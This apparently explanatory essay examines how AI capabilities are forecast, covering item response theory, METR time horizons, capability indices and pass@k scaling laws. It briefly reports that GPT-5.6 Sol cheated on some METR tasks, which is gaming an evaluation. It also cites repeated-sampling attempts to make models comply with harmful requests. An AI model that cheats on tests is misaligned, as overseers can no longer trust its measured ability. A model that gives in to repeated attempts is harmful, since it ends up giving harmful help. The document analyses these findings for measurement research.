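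The savings are also smaller than Truong and colleagues report. Using 50 questions from each of the ten benchmarks takes 500 questions, which is 98.7% fewer than the full 37,682. Their figure of 99.9% compares the 50 questions for a single benchmark with the total for all ten. Calibration also requires full results for five of the 25 mixtures, so a study starting from scratch would still need about 21% of the original queries. The saving grows when other researchers reuse the estimated difficulties for new models.

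Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) suggests that the method could save millions of dollars in training costs. The direct saving, however, is in testing, because developers must still train the small models before testing them.

### Why the method failed on three benchmarks

Truong and colleagues attribute the failures to questions that are too much alike, arguing that nearly identical questions provide little information about differences in ability. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation was 0.19 for estimated difficulty and 0.14 for estimated discrimination. The figures were 0.29 and 0.30 for HellaSwag, compared with 0.55 and 0.61 for ARC Challenge.

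Similarity alone can't explain the low information, because fifty identical questions measure ability well if they discriminate strongly and match the model's level, as the earlier example showed. The information curves for BoolQ and HellaSwag are low and flat across the range of abilities, which suggests low discrimination. The probability of a correct choice then barely changes as models improve. A narrow spread of discriminations makes the problem worse, because adaptive testing has no unusually informative questions to pick.

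BoolQ may have had no trend to find. In *DataDecide*, it was the only one of the ten benchmarks on which the models' performance was trivial. Small models gave no useful ranking of data mixtures on it, and the only models that gave a better one were partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

Truong and colleagues call HellaSwag extremely noisy, but Heineman and colleagues found a much higher signal-to-noise ratio for it than for ARC Challenge. *DataDecide* also reports that small models can predict more than 80% of HellaSwag's pairwise rankings with 0.01% of the target model's compute, if researchers rank the small models by the likelihood of the answers.

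The 50-question limit may explain part of the failure. HellaSwag's average is steady only because the noise in individual questions cancels out over thousands of them. At the median noise level that Haupt and colleagues measured, the average of 50 independent questions would have a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. But the ordinary fits showed no reliable trend on HellaSwag either, so extrapolating a curve may simply work less well than ranking small models directly.

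### Predicting hard questions from easy ones

Under item response theory, an ability measured on easy questions should also apply to hard ones. Truong and colleagues tested this by splitting each benchmark into an easy and a hard half by the probability of the correct choice, averaged over all checkpoints. They estimated each checkpoint's ability from the easy half alone, then combined it with the known difficulties of the hard questions to predict the scaling curve on the hard half.

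The predictions closely matched the real curves in the plotted examples, including one in which abilities measured on ARC Easy were used to predict the curve for ARC Challenge. Abilities measured separately on those two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.99. The ranking of models by ability was also similar across most of the ten benchmarks, with BoolQ the main exception.

This is good evidence that one number captures much of the difference between these models. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because the difficulties of the hard questions were estimated from other models that had already answered them. A fair baseline would be the average score that calibration models with the same training compute got on the hard half of the questions. If that average predicts a new model's score equally well, measuring the model's ability on easy questions adds nothing to the forecast.

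An earlier draft by Truong and colleagues did include a comparison, but its baseline was bound to overestimate accuracy on the hard questions. They fitted an ordinary curve to accuracy on the easy questions and used it unchanged for the hard ones, where accuracy is lower by construction.

### Could the method forecast when an ability emerges?

Decision accuracy measures how well a forecast ranks data mixtures at a fixed model size, not whether it predicts when accuracy will rise. The experiment also contains little emergence to forecast. The largest *DataDecide* models used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Wu and Lo put the emergence threshold for MMLU some 40 times higher, at about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The *DataDecide* models could still score above chance on MMLU because the test scored the text of each option instead of asking for a letter, which is easier for small models.

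A bigger obstacle is that calibration needs models that can solve the questions. If every model gets a question wrong, a difficulty of 10 fits the results better than 5, and 100 fits better still. Researchers can keep the estimate finite by assuming that extreme difficulties are unlikely, but the estimate then mostly reflects that assumption.

Probabilities could in principle solve this problem. In the invented example, models with 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP have pass rates of about 0.000045 and 0.00034 on the hardest question. If a researcher could measure these rates exactly, ln(p / (1 − p)) would be −10 and −8. A straight line through those points correctly predicts a 50% pass rate at 10²⁶ FLOP, using models with at most a ten-thousandth of that compute. But this prediction depends entirely on the shape of the curve's lower tail. A cumulative normal curve through the same two pass rates reaches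 50% at about 10^28.6 FLOP, roughly 400 times as much compute.

Truong and colleagues didn't test such an extrapolation. They describe the calibration set as five data mixtures and mention no limit on model size, so it probably included the 1-billion-parameter models trained on those mixtures. That is fine for a developer who has already trained a few full-size models and wants to rank more mixtures. But in a test of emergence, it would leak information from the target scale, because the difficulties would reflect how models of that size had done on each question.

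The method needs question difficulties estimated from earlier models, which limits it to established benchmarks. To forecast an emergence threshold fairly, researchers would have to calibrate every question using only models trained with less compute than a set cut-off.

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the ability estimate gives little extra warning of emergence. Under the one-parameter formula, two models that answer the same questions and get the same number right receive the same estimate, no matter which ones they got right. The two-parameter formula gives more weight to questions with higher discrimination, but the estimate still depends only on a weighted count of correct answers, so it stays flat if that count does.

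The earlier draft by Truong and colleagues shows this in practice. They tested models at each training checkpoint with 100 adaptively chosen questions, and estimated ability fluctuated less than accuracy on 100 random questions. But ability jumped much as accuracy on the full benchmark did, and they concluded that neither measure solves the problem of emergence and predictability. The probability of the correct choice rose more smoothly, but on MMLU a plain average over 50 questions tracked it at least as well as the item response model did.

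A smooth forecast of this probability still has to be converted into a forecast of accuracy. In the ICML version, the researchers adjust the probability of the correct answer for its length in characters. If they do this in the usual way, by taking the geometric mean probability per character, a 20-character answer with a total probability of one in a million gets a value of about 0.50. A question's "difficulty" is then the ability at which this adjusted value reaches 0.5, which may be far from the ability at which the model starts choosing the right option.

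The formulas also can't represent a question on which models get worse before they get better, a pattern Wu and Lo report for hard questions. Ability rises steadily with compute, so the probability of a correct answer must rise too as long as discrimination is positive. If the actual probabilities at three model sizes are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.25, the best fit will be nearly flat, and the question will look uninformative. A negative discrimination would fit the initial fall, but the forecast would then keep falling.

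The method is more promising for a developer who is catching up with existing models. The developer can estimate question difficulties from other companies' models, and then only has to extrapolate the ability of its own small models. But those difficulties must also apply to the new model family and test format. When Truong and colleagues compared difficulties from repeated sampling with those from a public leaderboard, the two sets agreed well on three benchmarks but not on the other three. They suggest the likely cause was differences in how the researchers ran the tests.

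### Shorter tests of existing models

Most work on item response theory for language models aims to measure current models with fewer questions, rather than to predict how larger ones will perform. For metabench, Kipnis and colleagues (2025) chose a fixed set of informative questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* instead uses Fisher information to choose questions separately for each model.

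The researchers calibrated six benchmarks on the results of 102 models from a public leaderboard. They then followed six other models through training, with 61 to 94 checkpoints each. In a simulated training run on HellaSwag, the most informative questions were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end, so no fixed set of questions would suit the whole run.

To check whether the shorter tests measured something general, they used the ranking on one benchmark to predict the accuracy ranking on another benchmark of the same capability. They also measured how much the results fluctuated between checkpoints, relative to overall improvement. The table compares adaptive tests with metabench and with Anchor Points, another method for choosing a small set of questions; lower numbers are better.

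| Questions per benchmark | Fixed test | Ranking error, fixed | Ranking error, adaptive | Fluctuation, fixed | Fluctuation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Anchor Points | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| 50 | Anchor Points | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 143 | metabench | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

With as many questions as metabench, the adaptive test ranked models no better in practice, but its results fluctuated less than a third as much. Less fluctuation would make small improvements during training easier to see and give forecasters cleaner data, though the researchers didn't use the data to predict the performance of later checkpoints or larger models.

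They fitted a separate ability scale for each benchmark because a single scale for all six gave worse results. This limits how far a forecaster can rely on the close agreement between benchmarks that Truong and colleagues found in models of similar design with at most 1 billion parameters.

Researchers have also applied these methods to safety benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight benchmarks, and reports predicting models' performance from 1–3% of the questions. Here too, "predicting" means estimating an existing model's answers to the remaining questions.

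### Whole benchmarks as items

Ho and colleagues apply the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks, with a model's score in place of the probability of a correct answer. They can then compare old and new models that were never run on the same benchmarks, provided that other models share benchmarks with both. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the same approach with regularly updated data and a different numerical scale.

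The ability scale is fixed by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The fit is reasonably good, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, but a single ability number per model can't capture every difference between models. Some Claude models did better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

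The index doesn't use training compute. Ho and colleagues forecast ability from time, by extending the trend in ability among models that were the best when released. They estimate that ability grows by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and predict that it will reach about 4.4 by October 2028. They call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend and whether those drivers will continue.

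The researchers also convert ability into the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. A formula fitted to about 60% of the models with known task lengths predicted the rest with an R² of 0.85. But the researchers split the models at random, so this tests how well the formula interpolates among existing models, not how well it extrapolates. They forecast a task length of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting an ability of 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of non-stop work or 48 weeks of 40 hours. Neither matches 17 weeks, so the forecast is only a rough guide.

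In principle, the same trend can predict when models will reach a given score on one benchmark. Suppose a new benchmark has a difficulty of 3.5 and a slope of 4. The formula gives GPT-5 a score of about 3%. If the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, they would reach 50% about a year and a half after GPT-5. This forecast gives a date rather than an amount of compute, but it does address timing, unlike decision accuracy.

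Its weak point is again the difficulty estimate. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models so far score on the flat part of the curve. In the example, if the true difficulty were 3.2 instead of 3.5, the 50% score would arrive more than six months earlier. Forecasts for the newest benchmarks would therefore tend to give dates that are too late.

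## Can difficulty be measured without the models being forecast?

If all existing models fail a question, their results can't show how hard it is. A measure from another source, such as how long a person takes to answer, would be available before any model had solved the question. It would also avoid the circularity of rating questions by the scores of the same models the forecast is based on. But it helps only if questions that are hard by this measure are also hard for models.

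### Human time as a scale of difficulty

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Most of its tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times average about five years of relevant experience, and a task's length is the geometric mean time of their successful attempts. When METR has no reliable timing, it mainly uses expert estimates.

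METR runs each model on every task several times and fits the curve

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and β is the steepness of the curve. At t = h the model succeeds half the time, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. This is the two-parameter item response formula, except that the difficulty, ln t, comes from human completion times and each model, rather than each question, has its own steepness.

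The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time follows from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, so β = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58. The curve then gives the following success rates.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
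| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 289 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 32 hours | 25% |
| 167 hours (a month of work) | 11% |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because none of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours.

METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, tested how well such curves predict a model's results on unfamiliar tasks. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. The most accurate of the curves it compared used the same steepness for every model, so one number per model predicted success on new tasks at least as well as two. The test used only existing models, so it doesn't show whether this holds for later ones.

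### From a time horizon to a date

METR forecasts later models by extending the trend in h. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend after expanding its task set from 170 to 228. The table shows how many days the leading models' horizon took to double.

| Models released | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

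The figures in the first row match partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. Growth looks faster in the later periods mainly because the new tasks changed the estimates for individual models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

Like the forecast by Ho and colleagues, a forecast from time horizons gives a date. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when models will succeed on half of all 40-hour tasks. On the expanded set, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, so it must grow 7.5-fold, or by 2.9 doublings. That takes about eight and a half months at the growth rate since 2024 and 19 months at the rate since 2019.

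It is also a forecast of an average. METR gives the example of GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to its horizon on the original tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually makes six attempts at each task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task in this range, it would succeed on all six attempts for only 1.6% of them.

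Tasks of the same length therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for models, and this spread makes METR's curves shallow. Suppose the spread accounts for the whole slope of 0.58, so that models go from always failing a task to always passing it at some point. The easiest fifth of 40-hour tasks would then become solvable before the horizon reached 3.7 hours, and the hardest fifth only after it passed about 430 hours. That gap is 6.8 doublings of the horizon, which would take 20 months at the faster rate and 3.7 years at the slower one. Knowing that people need 40 hours for a task therefore helps fairly little in predicting when models will first be able to do it.

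### How reliable are the horizons?

The longest tasks are the weakest part of the data. Only 31 tasks in the expanded set take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can't measure a model's horizon well without tasks that the model fails. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

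In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The following month, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

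Shorter tasks were scarce too. The LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's original data. It adds that their topics are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, even by accident.

The estimates also depend on how METR fits the curve. Until March 2026, the fit included a penalty on steep slopes, which METR now considers a mistake. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The slopes also became slightly steeper, so the 6.8 doublings in the earlier example are probably too many.

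Failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's horizon. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too long because of regression to the mean. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

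The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that grows with task length could still change the doubling time, for example if stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

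Even if the growth rate is steady, an error in a task's estimated length shifts the forecast for that task. If an expert's estimate is too low by a factor of four, the forecast date is two doublings too early, which is about six months at the faster rate and 13 months at the slower one.

### Equal times for people, unequal difficulty for models

Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used item response theory and a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI models, using data from 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose roughly in line with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made recent progress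 look faster than it was, because the trends since 2023 and 2024 both start with models whose horizons were only a few minutes.

Fithian's version predicted unseen results better than METR's, so a forecaster who relies on human time should probably use a similar conversion. But the conversion comes from models' answers, so for tasks much longer than any that models can do, a forecaster has to assume that the curve keeps its shape.

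The differences between kinds of task are even larger. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should be a fair guide to the hours of work involved, and METR has no explanation for this result. METR also mostly creates tasks that it expects models to manage within a year or two, so its choice of tasks depends on the models even if the times humans take do not.

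OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports estimated success rates for its agents on research work inside the company. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks requiring two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks requiring four to eight hours. Putting the October figures into METR's formula, with each range represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a slope of 0.66 and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. That horizon is a fifth of METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

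Part of the gap may arise because METR's professionals start without any background on a task, so they probably take longer than people who do similar work every day. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes the gap to the messiness of real work and argues that it is growing.

In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If the two kinds of task took people equally long, this difference would match the effect of about a 40-fold change in task length, at a slope of 0.66. Someone forecasting a particular ability may therefore learn more from the kind of work than from its duration.

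*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

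### Rating the demands of a question

If different kinds of work need different skills, a forecaster may need several scales instead of one. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses 18 rubrics to rate each question's demands, such as how much reasoning or knowledge it takes. The rating is automatic and doesn't depend on whether any model has solved the question.

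They applied the rubrics to 63 tasks and 15 language models, then used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. These predictions were better than those from text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) or a fine-tuned language model. The advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks that were not in the predictor's training data. This is better evidence than a good fit to familiar questions, because forecasters also have to deal with new ones.

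But the predictions were for models whose results on other questions were already known. To forecast a larger model, a researcher would also have to extrapolate its abilities. In an invented example, models can handle reasoning at level 2 with 10²² FLOP, level 3 with 10²³ and level 4 with 10²⁴. A straight line predicts level 5 at 10²⁵. That is right only if the step from 4 to 5 is as large for models as the earlier steps, which it may not be, because people wrote the rubric. Equal increases in human time are not equal steps in difficulty for models, as Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows.

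### Can language models judge difficulty?

Timing people is slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to have a language model read each question and estimate its difficulty. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels*, using 1,443 multiple-choice reading and writing questions from a college admission test, each labelled easy, medium or hard. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes confusing easy with hard four times as heavily as missing by one level.

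| Method | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ConvBERT, a small model trained on labelled questions | 0.625 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4.1, best setting | 0.578 | 0.600 |
| Classifier using linguistic features | 0.549 | 0.548 |
| GPT-4.1, default setting | 0.447 | 0.503 |
| GPT-5, default setting | 0.198 | 0.457 |
| GPT-5.4, default setting | 0.197 | 0.404 |

The 217 test questions are too few to rank the top three methods with confidence. GPT-4.1's best figure is also slightly inflated, because the researchers picked it from many combinations of prompts and settings after seeing the results.

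The newer models did worse because they underestimated how hard the questions were. GPT-5.4 rated about 95% of the hard questions as easy or medium, and GPT-5 did so for all of them. Wang, Jiao and colleagues suggest a "curse of knowledge", in which a capable model fails to identify what makes a question hard for a student. When they told GPT-5 to answer as a weak student, its kappa rose from 0.136 to 0.433 on a slightly different set of questions, but the same instruction made little difference for most other models.

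The rank correlations are less discouraging. GPT-5's rank correlation is not far below that of GPT-4.1 at its default setting, although its kappa is less than half as high. GPT-5 therefore ranks questions partly correctly but sets its thresholds for "medium" and "hard" far too high. A forecaster could adjust the thresholds using questions of known difficulty. Rubrics might also help, because a rater using one judges what a question requires rather than how hard it seems.

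Even perfect predictions of these labels would only show what is hard for students. Wang, Jiao and colleagues report that Park and colleagues (2024) had 65 language models answer test questions and estimated each question's difficulty from the answers. These estimates had a correlation of only 0.35 with the difficulties from ordinary test calibration.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, found much closer agreement between models' failures and people's opinions. They calculated difficulty from the results of 30 models on 35,550 questions, giving more weight to failures by strong models. Their ratings matched the consensus of human judges 90% of the time, while ratings from three item response models matched it only 50% to 53% of the time. The apparent gap between human and model difficulty therefore depends heavily on how researchers turn failures into ratings. Agreement with individual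 judges was lower, between 37% and 74% for the ten whose results the paper lists. The method also can't rank the questions that every model fails, because it gives them all the same top rating.

### How closely do the two kinds of difficulty need to agree?

Suppose the compute at which questions become solvable has a standard deviation of 1.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, as in one of the earlier invented benchmarks. If an outside measure of difficulty is linearly related to the logarithm of this compute, with correlation r, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 1.5 × √(1 − r²). The table converts this error into a factor of compute.

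| Correlation with difficulty for models | Typical error in compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32-fold |
| 0.35 | 25-fold |
| 0.60 | 16-fold |
| 0.80 | 8-fold |
| 0.90 | 4.5-fold |

A correlation of 0.35 is barely better than knowing nothing about the question. Using a language model to guess human difficulty adds a second source of error. If GPT-4.1's judgements correlate at 0.60 with human difficulty, human difficulty correlates at 0.35 with difficulty for models, and the errors are unrelated, the combined correlation is only 0.21. The errors may be related, since a language model might share other models' weaknesses, but nobody has shown that this makes its guesses more useful for forecasting.

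The agreement is also likely to be worst for the questions that matter most. A forecaster who knew only how long tasks take humans would expect GPT-5 to succeed about half the time on any two-hour task, and would therefore underestimate the difficulty of the two-hour tasks that GPT-5 always fails. More generally, when models keep failing questions that an outside measure rates as manageable, the measure is probably missing whatever makes those questions hard for them. A forecaster can correct for this by raising the estimated difficulty after repeated failures, but the estimate then depends on the models' results again.

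## What do questions that models almost never solve reveal?

A model that fails a question in an ordinary test may still answer it correctly once in a thousand attempts. Forecasters can measure this low success rate before accuracy starts to rise, usually with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A rare success shows that more training might lead the model to answer the question reliably, but not how much more training that would take.

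### Many attempts at one question

If a model answers an item correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt, it has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. The probability that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

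In practice, researchers have to estimate p. Putting the measured share of correct answers into the formula gives a pass@k that is too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a curved function of p. The standard estimator avoids this bias. It uses n attempts, of which c are correct, and calculates how often k attempts picked from those n would include a correct one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

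Here choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts from n. With one correct answer in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 0.50, while the simpler formula gives 0.41. If none of the attempts succeed, both formulas give zero for every k, whether the question is impossible for the model or very hard.

### Why benchmarks and single questions follow different laws

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how the share of problems solved at least once grows with the number of attempts, over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The curves often fitted the formula

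−ln(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each model and benchmark. Once a model has solved most of the problems, the left side is close to the share still unsolved. That share falls as a power of k, far more slowly than the exponential fall on each problem.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the difference to the hardest items. Let the density f(p) describe how common each single-attempt success rate p is among the items. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if f(p) is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero.

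In one direction, the proof starts from the average failure rate, the integral of (1 − p)^k × f(p) over all values of p. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is negligible unless p is small, at most a few times 1/k. If f(p) = A × p^(b − 1) in that region, substituting u = kp turns the integral into

A × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This is the power law.

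One can also infer the distribution of success rates from the curve. The items still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with success rates below about 1/k. If the unsolved share shrinks as k^(−b), the share of items with rates below p must shrink as p^b. To derive the density from that share, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that no items have a rate of exactly zero and that the density doesn't oscillate wildly.

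The published proofs have two small gaps. First, they assume a density that is continuous down to zero, which is impossible when b is below 1 because p^(b − 1) then grows without limit as p approaches zero. Requiring continuity only above zero fixes this. Second, they bound the contribution of the easier items by a constant, e^(−c), which doesn't shrink as k grows. Letting c grow slowly with k fixes that.

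The Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, gives a concrete case. If success rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, the average failure rate for large k tends to

Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × k^(−α)

With α = 0.5 and β = 1, this is about 0.089 at k = 100 and 0.0089 at k = 10,000. The table compares this benchmark with one that has the same average success rate on a single attempt, but where every item has a success rate of one third.

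| Attempts | Failure rate if every item has p = 1/3 | Failure rate with the Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.009 |

On the Beta benchmark, 10% of the items have a success rate below 1 in 100, and 1% have a rate below 1 in 10,000. These items hardly affect the score on a single attempt, but they account for almost all the failures that remain after many attempts.

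### Which models have a tail of very hard questions?

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the power law to Brown and colleagues' data, in which Pythia models made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems. The last three columns below are calculated from the fitted values of a and b. The figures for one attempt are the least reliable, because the power law is meant for large numbers of attempts (k).

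| Pythia model | b | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | Pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.194 | 0.03% | 4% | 26% |
| 160 million | 0.280 | 0.1% | 16% | 61% |
| 410 million | 0.286 | 0.4% | 23% | 67% |
| 1 billion | 0.315 | 0.4% | 28% | 74% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.336 | 1.7% | 42% | 83% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.348 | 1.4% | 42% | 84% |
| 12 billion | 0.370 | 1.6% | 47% | 87% |

The exponent b rises with model size, so extra attempts help the larger models more. Once most problems are solved, halving the unsolved share takes about 6.5 times as many attempts at b = 0.370, compared with 36 times at b = 0.194. The fit also implies that the largest model has a success rate below 1 in 10,000 on about 15% of the problems, or roughly 20 of the 128.

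The second set of data comes from Hughes and colleagues (2024), who repeatedly tried to get models to comply with 159 harmful requests. The results for six Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini models followed power laws with exponents between 0.256 and 0.492. The results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did not follow a power law. It complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so none of the requests had a very low success rate.

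Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that such tails are common because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties and because researchers pay more attention to data with a striking pattern. A new benchmark may therefore not have such a tail.

In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) had already derived the same kind of power law from a Beta distribution. He applied the distribution to failure rates instead of success rates, so his β corresponds to α above. For several models on mathematics and coding problems, β was about 0.35. This agrees with the Pythia exponents but is not independent evidence, because Levi also used Brown and colleagues' results.

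He also found that a different assumption fits about as well for large k. Suppose all items are equally hard, but each further attempt repeats more of the earlier ones, so that k attempts are worth only

1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ)

independent attempts, where κ sets how quickly new attempts lose value. The benchmark curve alone can't distinguish this from a spread of difficulties.

Schaeffer and colleagues plot each problem separately and report the expected exponential fall in failures. But their estimator uses only the total number of correct answers, so it would give a nearly exponential curve even if the attempts were correlated. Brown and colleagues drew the attempts independently, which is a better reason to reject Levi's alternative for these data. The success rates also differ greatly between problems, contradicting the assumption of equal difficulty.

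### Estimating the tail from fewer samples

Researchers usually find b by measuring pass@k at many values of k and fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the items' success rates and use it to calculate pass@k for any k. With 100 attempts per item, researchers can't measure a success rate of 1 in 10,000, but they can count the items that had no successes. To match that count, the fitted distribution must put about the right share of items near zero, where individual rates can't be measured.

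In simulations with a known exponent, this method reduced the relative error about tenfold, or equivalently, needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. On the real Pythia data, the two methods gave similar exponents when they used all the samples. The exponents agreed less closely on the harmful requests, probably because Hughes and colleagues stopped sampling after the first success. The large saving has therefore been shown only in simulations, where the method also did well when the assumed distribution was wrong.

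The method can't distinguish items the model would rarely solve from items it can never solve. Suppose 1% of the items on the Beta benchmark are impossible and the rest are as before. After 100 attempts, the unsolved share is 9.7% instead of 8.8%, a difference that is easy to miss. After 10,000 attempts, it is 1.9% instead of 0.9%, and it then levels off toward 1%. Levi allows for impossible items by adding a ceiling below 100% to his formula. Schaeffer and colleagues' fitted distributions have no such ceiling, so they predict that the model will eventually solve every item.

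A rare success may also be a lucky guess. Answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model guessing at random would have a 92% chance of at least one correct answer in 2,500 attempts. On a multiple-choice question with ten options, 50 random guesses would include the right one 99.5% of the time. A very low pass rate on such a question means the model consistently picks wrong options, or the answer key is wrong. Rare successes are more informative for programs and formal proofs, where a random answer has almost no chance of passing the check.

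### More attempts are not more training

Sampling compute is the computation a finished model uses to produce answers. Levi writes it as

F × (prompt tokens + answer tokens × k)

where F is the number of operations per token. It grows with k, while the training compute stays fixed.

According to the fitted curves for the Pythia models, the smallest model solves as many problems in 10,000 attempts as the largest does in about 20. The largest has about 170 times as many parameters, so each of its attempts takes roughly 170 times as much compute if the answers are equally long. Its 20 attempts would still take about a third as much compute as the smallest model's 10,000. This comparison leaves out the much larger amount of compute needed to train the largest model.

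Pass@k therefore shows which problems a small model can sometimes solve, but not when a larger model will solve them reliably. Suppose two items both have a success rate of 1 in 10,000, so that even unlimited samples from the current model would not distinguish them. A tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the odds of success by 10 on the first item and by 100 on the second. If these trends continue, the first item reaches a 50% success rate after a 10,000-fold increase in compute and the second after a 100-fold increase.

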